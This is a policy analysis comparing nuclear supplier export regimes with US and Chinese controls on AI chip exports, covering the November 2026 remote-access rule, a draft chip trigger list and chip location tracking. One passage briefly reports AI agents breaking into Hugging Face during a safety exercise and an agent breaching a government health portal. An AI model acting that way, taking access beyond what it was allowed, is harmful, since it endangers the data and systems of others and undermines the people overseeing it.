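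The Zangger Committee also kept working, and Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States all remained members. In November 2025 it clarified that its controls on heavy water apply only to exports for use in reactors. It has been less successful in changing its conditions of supply. In 2005 it reported that it was discussing whether to require full-scope safeguards, in a paper submitted by China and 34 other members, but its 2026 paper still contains only the original conditions. The two papers do not show who opposed the change, but China had an obvious reason to, because under the new rule it could not have argued that its sales to Pakistan met the Committee's conditions.

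The NPT's review conference ended without agreement on 22 May 2026, for the third time in a row, Geo News reported in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Russia had blocked agreement at the previous conference, in 2022. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that Russia and China now obstruct measures against Iran and North Korea that they once supported. It adds that both have rejected American demands that buyers of nuclear technology accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

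Russia and China also have more to sell than they did in the 1990s. In 2017 Hibbs reported that Russia hoped to sell power plants to more than twenty countries, including Egypt, Turkey and Bangladesh, and that China was preparing to sell to a similarly wide range of countries, while North American, European and Japanese companies were in financial trouble. In March 2026 the head of another Chinese reactor company, China General Nuclear Power, said that it would continue to expand abroad, according to Xinhua's *Participants at Nuclear Energy Summit pledge safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026). Most of the officials Hibbs interviewed did not expect either country to sell listed goods to a weapons programme. Some Western experts worried instead that competition would weaken safety and security standards.

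The United States may also be testing the rules. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement that could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium to up to 20 per cent without adopting the Additional Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) notes that Washington led the tightening of the NSG's rules on enrichment exports in 2011. It is uncertain whether a sale would break those rules because, according to Hibbs, the group did not make the Additional Protocol compulsory. If the United States exported enrichment technology on these terms, it would find it harder to ask Russia or China for stricter ones.

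### China as a party to supplier rules

China accepted the supplier rules in stages and gave up little at first each time. The Zangger Committee's conditions allowed it to keep selling reactors to Pakistan, and membership opened the way to American nuclear technology. It joined the NSG only after agreeing to supply the second Chashma reactor. As a member, it continued to put its exports to Pakistan under inspection and helped with technical work on the control lists, but it did not let the full-scope safeguards rule interfere with its closest strategic partnership.

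The Soviet Union was not much stricter with important customers, as its early deliveries of heavy water to India showed. But it supported full-scope safeguards and seldom brought other disputes into the group. A former American participant told Hibbs of "an understanding with the Soviets that we would keep our politics out". China and the United States have had no such understanding. Washington promoted India partly to counter Chinese power, and China tied India's membership to China's own exclusion from the missile group.

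China's record offers more reason to expect compliance with precise technical rules than with exemptions that each member interprets for itself. As far as the public record of its reactor sales shows, China kept its promise to sell only to inspected plants, and outsiders could check this because the IAEA was present. The exemption for earlier agreements depended on documents that China did not have to produce. Before admitting China in 2004, the members could have asked for a complete list of its existing contracts. The list would not have let them stop the later reactors, but it would have made it hard for China to claim that it had already promised to supply them.

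## US and Chinese AI chip exports, 2022–2026

American companies design most of the advanced AI chips that other countries buy. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, cannot meet demand at home and sells only small quantities abroad. The United States has required licences for many chip exports since 2022 and has changed its rules for third countries several times. China restricts exports of materials used to make chips and limits imports of American chips, but its known measures set no conditions on how foreign buyers use Chinese chips. The two governments agreed on an AI dialogue in September 2026, but by December neither had publicly linked it to chip sales in third countries.

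### Who can supply the chips

Nvidia and AMD, the main American suppliers, design their chips and pay other companies to make them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it.

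The United States therefore depends on three other governments to make its export controls work. It has reduced this dependence by claiming authority over many goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 it claimed authority over more foreign-made items and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The United States had no comparable legal authority over the reprocessing plants that France and West Germany were selling in 1975.

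China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. American controls keep Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* compares the specifications of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. The speeds below are in petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) for calculations with 8-bit numbers.

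| Chip | Release | Speed (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | Late 2025 | 10 | 8 |
| Nvidia R200 (Rubin) | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 (preliminary) | 38.4 |

By these figures, one Rubin chip is more than 17 times as fast as Huawei's newest chip. The H200 figure is probably Nvidia's best-case speed, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. In ordinary use, the H200 reaches about 2 petaflops, twice the speed of the Ascend 950DT. The Ascend's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's, and memory speed matters most for running a trained model.

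Huawei compensates by linking many chips, up to 15,488 in one of its new clusters. The clusters use a lot of electricity, so Tom's Hardware expects them to be less competitive where customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD.

### How many chips Huawei makes and sells abroad

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. He was defending the controls, so he had a reason to prefer a low figure. Three months later Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

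In September 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 AI computing systems, each combining hundreds of chips, to over 370 customers, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. If each system had 384 chips, the size of one of Huawei's standard models, the systems would contain about 384,000 chips in total. This is only a rough estimate, since the systems differ in size and Huawei also sells chips in smaller servers.

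Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is weak evidence of how Ascend chips would sell elsewhere, because the US and Chinese governments have both limited Nvidia's sales in China. Morgan Stanley expects domestic companies to supply 86 per cent of the Chinese market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025.

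Xu also said in September that Huawei could not meet demand in China and had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way". He said it supplied limited volumes to some countries with particularly strong demand, but did not name them or give figures. Tom's Hardware attributes the shortage partly to SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the chips, which has struggled to increase production on its 7-nanometre process. TSMC introduced its own 7-nanometre process in 2018.

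Huawei is still looking for customers abroad. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (Straits Times, 2026) names Malaysia and Egypt as markets it is exploring, and *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports that it is also considering Latin America. On 30 November, Huawei's cloud business began selling foreign customers access to clusters of Ascend 950 chips, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026). A company can rent out computing this way without handing over any chips, so export rules that covered only shipments would not apply.

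### American rules for third countries, 2022–2025

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first American controls, which it said were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". A year later, it added more products and countries to close loopholes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, 2023). Exporters then needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

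In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have regulated AI chip exports worldwide. It would have allowed nearly unrestricted sales to 18 close allies, limited how many chips most other countries could buy, and continued to block most sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Companies and several governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

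On the day it abandoned the rule, 13 May 2025, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world risked violating American export controls. An early version of the announcement had said that using them was a violation. BIS presumed that Huawei had designed the chips with American software or had them made with American equipment, and that nobody had obtained the necessary licence. American rules forbid anyone to knowingly use goods made or exported in violation of the controls. By this reasoning, a Malaysian data centre that bought Ascend chips from Huawei could break American law even if no American company was involved.

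China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped to carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A data centre could therefore face legal risks whether it bought Huawei's Ascend chips or refused them on American instructions. The American warning named chips that Huawei has since begun to replace with the 950 series, but the same reasoning would apply to any Ascend chip made with American equipment. The United States was trying to keep third countries from buying a rival's chips at all, which it did not try to do with Soviet reactors under the nuclear rules.

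### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with individual buyers. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, allowing each the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

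In July 2026 the department went further and let the UAE government and approved companies buy AI chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The change also covered military equipment, satellites and, according to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026), technology for oil and gas production.

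The department justified the decision mainly by citing the UAE's decades of cooperation against Iran, its part in the American and Israeli military campaign that began in February 2026, its trade with the United States, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. The Soviet Union had similarly used reactor exports to support its allies. A supplier that uses exports as a reward will find it awkward to promise a rival that it will treat all buyers alike.

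### Smuggling and rented computing

Some chips have reached China illegally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere. American authorities had reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments to trace the chips, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

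Investigators have proved much less about Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, about 30 times the value in the Hao Global case. It denies diverting any to China. In late October 2026 news organisations reported on ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive, and Huang resigned on 12 November. China's foreign ministry rejected accusations that it had used her to spy on him. Critics faulted Commerce officials for not acting on the company earlier.

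Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could also rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. It was unclear whether American rules allowed this. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity did not count as an export, since the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Renting an AI chip can be nearly as useful as owning it, because its value lies in the calculations it makes. The nuclear suppliers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when a country could learn to build a plant without importing one.

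### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule on 15 November 2026 that took effect four days later. It is the most detailed US attempt so far to control what happens to chips in third countries.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H200s, or fewer than 90 of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips. Data centres that operate together as one system are counted together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting the chips between them.

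The exporter must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the Chinese users, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Operators that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The restrictions also apply if a centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content to consumers.

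BIS also extended licensing to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion:

| Buyer | Licence needed for advanced AI chips in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate | Yes; BIS considers H200-class chips case by case |
| About 40 countries covered before the new rule | Yes, in general |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for qualifying American companies, whose suppliers must report the sales |
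| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except when only preapproved buyers are involved |
| Data centres anywhere that provide Chinese companies with computing above the limit | Yes |
| Most other buyers, including most American allies | No |

The figure for countries covered earlier comes from Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule also lets BIS add countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, and the United States could blacklist companies involved. Malaysia had already announced that its data centres would have to disclose their power use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Of these measures, Malaysia's requirement is the most similar to the declarations that states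 make to the IAEA, though Malaysia would collect the information itself.

The rule may not last in its present form. BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that authority. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

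The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the United States can refuse some buyers at little cost while chips are scarce. Huawei is in a similar position, with more orders in China than it can fill, but both shortages could end.

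### H200 sales to China

While tightening the rules for third countries, the United States also allowed some chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations older than Nvidia's Rubin chips but still has more raw speed than the chips Huawei sold in 2026. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X case by case, instead of presuming denial.

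Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on these sales. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers or reduce the supply available to them. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The US government also collected a 25 per cent tariff when the chips passed through the country. Except for the buyer checks, these conditions mainly protect American supply and revenue and verify what the chips can do, whereas the nuclear suppliers required inspectors to follow the goods after delivery.

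By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them. These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent's chips would provide 200 times as much computing as a foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

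Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. In July 2026 a Commerce official called the sales "minimal". Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October, for the H200 and related products. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into mainland China, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The $2.4 billion cannot cover all the chips in Hong Kong, because that would be only $4,000 each, far below the usual price. Unless the 600,000 estimate is too high, Nvidia must have booked most of them in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales.

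On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* contrasts the decision with the company's years of lobbying for access. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had already largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Three days after the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on older chips were needed. As of early December the US still permitted the shipments, but Nvidia was not making them.

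### China's own controls

China's strongest controls are on materials. It dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products that contained even small amounts of its rare earths, and that it would review applications involving advanced chips case by case. These rules closely resembled US controls on foreign-made goods. China suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States.

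China also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics, to the United States. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. When Washington issued its November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures to protect "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". The broader truce was to run until 10 January 2027.

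China also restricts exports of some AI technology, and its list of controlled technologies has included certain recommendation algorithms since 2020. By keeping out H200s, Beijing encourages Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. These measures protect Chinese industry or put pressure on the United States. China's 1997 nuclear export regulation requires foreign buyers of nuclear goods to accept checks on their use, but none of these measures requires that of foreign buyers of Ascend chips.

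### Danger, influence and business

American officials describe chip exports in all three ways. BIS (2026) said when announcing the November rule that it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes and to keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security. Kessler defended H200 sales in January 2026, saying they would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem", the hardware and software that developers come to rely on. Huang had argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. In the UAE, chips were part of a wider alliance.

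In public statements, the Chinese government mostly describes American restrictions as a threat to China's development. Its support for Huawei serves both self-sufficiency and influence, since Beijing backs efforts to sell Chinese chips, models and other AI technology abroad as a package, according to The Straits Times. Huawei's executives talk about capacity and demand.

Both governments have reasons to sell abroad that have little to do with the dangers of AI. The United States worries that its chips will reach China through third countries, and China complains that Washington wants to limit China's access to computing. Neither government has publicly described a danger from third countries having many AI chips that is comparable to the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both feared.

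### The AI dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise very close. The governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. They expected the next exchange by the end of November, a date also given in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

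On 10 November Bessent described the agenda in more detail. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in control, and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agenda he described did not include export rules.

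Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer version, in which Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI in general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

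Chips were prominent in the news, but neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's summary of the talks mentioned them, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Those disputes were about what China could buy or use. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the two leaders discussed conditions for selling chips to other countries. They expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

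## Could the United States and China agree on chip export rules

The United States and China could probably make a narrow joint promise about chip exports, but they are unlikely to agree soon on anything like the trigger list of 1974. Common rules would be easier because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, officials can define most of the chips with a formula, and China still sells few of them abroad. But the two governments have not agreed on what harm other countries could do with the chips, and they have no treaty to build on and no agency to inspect data centres. The United States is also trying to stop China from getting the same goods that the rules would cover.

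### Which conditions hold

The United States and the Soviet Union both feared that certain countries would get the bomb, and Washington and Beijing have now begun to name shared dangers from AI. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two recent incidents that give both governments reason to worry. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

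These agents belonged to an American company, and no third country had imported chips to run them. India's 1974 test, by contrast, used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, so export rules were an obvious response. An attacker may need few chips, because it can download a model that someone else has trained. Export rules would be most effective against a country that wanted to train its own dangerous model, and neither government has publicly named such a country.

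China's commercial position resembles the Soviet Union's in 1974. Chinese customers take nearly all the chips Huawei can make, so conditions on foreign sales would cost China little today. American companies have most of the foreign market, so conditions that put buyers off would hurt mainly them.

The supply of chips is more concentrated than the nuclear trade was. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips. No government outside the two rivals could undercut them as easily as France could in 1975. But China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would probably refuse to join a suppliers' group that included Taiwan's government. The other countries with key companies, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands,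 are American allies. The Soviet Union brought three allies into the London group, whereas China has no ally that makes advanced chips.

No agency inspects data centres, whereas the IAEA had existed for 14 years when the Zangger Committee first met. Chip exports also have no equivalent of Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires safeguards on nuclear exports, so American and Chinese officials would have to agree that chip sales need conditions before they could discuss which chips. The September agreement on a dialogue does not go that far. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the agreement's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

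### Larger sales and a disputed harm

In the earlier example, each reactor supplier could gain 3 by undercutting the other, but this would do a harm *d* to both. For a gain of *g*, a supplier does not benefit from undercutting if its discount factor is at least 1 − *d*/*g*. The numbers below are invented, like those in the earlier example.

| Situation | Gain, *g* | Harm, *d* | Minimum discount factor |
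|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor suppliers | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sales four times as large | 12 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Sales four times as large, half the harm | 12 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| A supplier with few chips to spare | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A supplier that sees no harm | 12 | 0 | None is high enough |

Larger sales make the rules fragile, because a supplier will then resist cheating only if it values future earnings almost as much as present ones. The gain from cheating may be even larger for chips, since a buyer that builds its software around one company's processors is likely to order the next generation from that company.

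Huawei and Nvidia currently have few chips to spare, and both have customers waiting. Neither can gain much by undercutting the other while the shortage lasts, so common rules would be easiest to agree on now. Huawei will gain more from undercutting as it expands production.

Agreement is harder when the two governments disagree about how much harm the exports do. The rules last only if both suppliers keep them, so they depend on the commitment of the less worried supplier. Suppose sales are four times as large, and Washington puts the harm at 12 while Beijing puts it at 1. Washington then has no reason to cheat, but Beijing will comply only if its discount factor is at least 0.92, meaning it values a gain in the next period at 92 percent or more of the same gain now.

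Washington worries most that third countries will pass chips or computing power to Chinese companies. China would benefit from such transfers, so it would not enforce a rule against them, however much it valued future cooperation. Joint rules would have to address harms that both governments want to prevent, which excludes most of what the American rules for third countries are now meant to do.

### A draft trigger list

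The Zangger Committee could list a pressure vessel by describing it. A chip list would have to use numbers, because processors for data centres and for computer games can look much alike. American rules already score chips by "total processing performance", as Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*:

score = 2 × *M* × *b*

Here *M* is the highest number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the number of bits in each operation. The formula includes a 2 because each operation combines a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually count the two separately, so the score is the advertised speed multiplied by the number of bits. Officials ignore the extra speed that some chips reach by skipping zeros.

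A chip counts as advanced if it scores 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A score of 1,600 is enough if the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. Without this density test, a company could sell several small, efficient chips in place of one large one.

A list for American and Chinese exporters might therefore begin like this:

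1. Processors designed or marketed for data centres that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more.
2. Circuit boards and servers that contain such processors.
3. An exemption for buyers whose purchases from all sellers total less than 1 million points in twelve months, or about 63 H200s.

As under the nuclear rules, the buyer would promise not to misuse the goods, to accept checks and to resell only on the same terms. The exemption for small purchases would count a buyer's orders from all sellers together, because brokers got around the one-tonne limit on heavy water by splitting their orders.

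The table applies the first entry to five chips. The H200 and H20 speeds come from Nvidia. The Ascend 910B and 910C speeds come from *Ascend to Science* (2026), a study of Huawei's chips for scientific computing, and the 950DT speed comes from Tom's Hardware. The H20 is a weaker model that Nvidia designed for China to fit under the American limits.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Score | Listed? |
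|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,800 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 295 at 16 bits | 4,718 | Only if dense enough |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 758 at 16 bits | 12,100 | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 | Yes |

The 910C consists of two processors in one package, and the study gives 379 for each. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the same two-part design. A control list would have to state that the package counts as one chip, just as the Zangger Committee ruled that the top plate of a pressure vessel counts on its own.

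The 910B falls just 82 points short of the limit. It would still be on the list unless its area exceeded about 797 square millimetres, which is close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one piece. But its speed is in doubt. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B, and researchers who took one apart estimated about 400 trillion operations per second, which would give a score of 6,400. Two honest licensing officers could reach different results for the same chip if the seller kept its specifications secret.

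Independent testing would solve this. The United States already requires it for H200s sold to China under a January 2026 BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026). The laboratory must be American and free of Chinese control, and it may test a sample from each batch. Huawei is unlikely to send its chips to such a laboratory, so a joint list would need one that both sides trusted, perhaps in a third country.

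A chip's score also depends on the number format. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia's B300, without skipping zeros, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. Multiplying the trillions of operations per second by the number of bits gives scores of 36,000 and 56,000. American rules use the highest score, and a joint list would have to do the same or specify which formats count.

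Chip thresholds would also go out of date much faster than the nuclear list did. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips grew by an average of 69 per cent a year between 2007 and 2025, a rate that increases speed eightfold in four years. If each change needed consensus, either country could keep an old limit in place by refusing to discuss a new one.

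Governments may also set limits to fit the products they want to sell. The January rule allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 and has bandwidth of about 6,000, which suggests that officials chose the limits to include it. American and Chinese negotiators would each have reason to push for a limit just above their own best-selling export.

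The buyer's promise would be the hardest part of an agreement to draft. Buyers of nuclear goods promised not to make a specific object, an explosive device, and missing plutonium could reveal a breach. Counting chips would not reveal that one had helped plan a cyberattack, because it would still be in its rack. Both governments might accept a ban on attacks against hospitals or power grids, but the checks would have to show what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

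### What the list would leave out

A buyer can link many weaker chips to match the computing power of stronger ones. About 5,070 H20s together reach the limit of 12 million points in the American rule of November 2026, but a list based on single chips would let all of them through. Linking so many chips wastes some of their speed, though this matters less for running a trained model, because the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20 because of its memory and connections, although its score was under the limit for a single chip.

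Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the company's two-part chips, which would together score about 4.7 million, as much as 294 H200s. Negotiators could cover clusters by counting the total score of the chips each buyer receives, but every seller would then have to report small sales of ordinary chips too.

Renting is a bigger gap, because a data centre can change its customers quickly without any chip crossing a border. The November rule covers direct rentals and customers that train or provide models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But it applies only to American-controlled chips and to customers from China and other embargoed countries. It does not cover a data centre full of Huawei's Ascend chips, or one that Huawei runs itself.

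A common rule on rented computing would have to treat a service as an export. BIS began to do this only in November, and its legal authority to do so is disputed. The London suppliers extended their rules to cover drawings of nuclear plants as well as the plants themselves, and negotiators could similarly add rented computing to a list of controlled chips.

Chip-making equipment is the third gap. The 2025 draft treaty points out that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. China has few advanced machines to sell, so it could promise to limit sales to third countries without giving up much. But China is the customer Washington most wants to keep from getting such machines, and discussing them would immediately bring the American embargo into the talks.

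### What could replace safeguards

The IAEA's accounting relies on the fact that plutonium for a bomb has to come out of a reactor. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls by themselves cannot verify how a buyer uses a chip, detect that a buyer has passed it on, or stop an excluded company from renting chips or combining weaker ones. Governments and companies have proposed three kinds of checks, and each addresses part of the problem.

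Location checks come closest to existing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message that it can answer only by using a secret key stored on it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur can answer a server in Singapore, some 300 kilometres away, in little more than 3 milliseconds. If the chip were smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted the key. A busy network can also delay an answer, so a slow one does not prove that the chip has moved. A disconnected chip does not answer at all.

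Companies disagree in public about whether chip tracking can work at scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia. But his account gained support on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track a processor's location for American audits.

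The legal basis was nearly complete in early December. Congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, 2026). The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. The version a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to do so and a choice of about four methods, only one of which is location checks (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

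China has already objected to tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American calls for tracking functions. Beijing would probably be just as suspicious of an American server that queried Ascend chips in Malaysia. Each government could run the checks on its own companies' chips and share the results, but then each would have to trust the other's reports.

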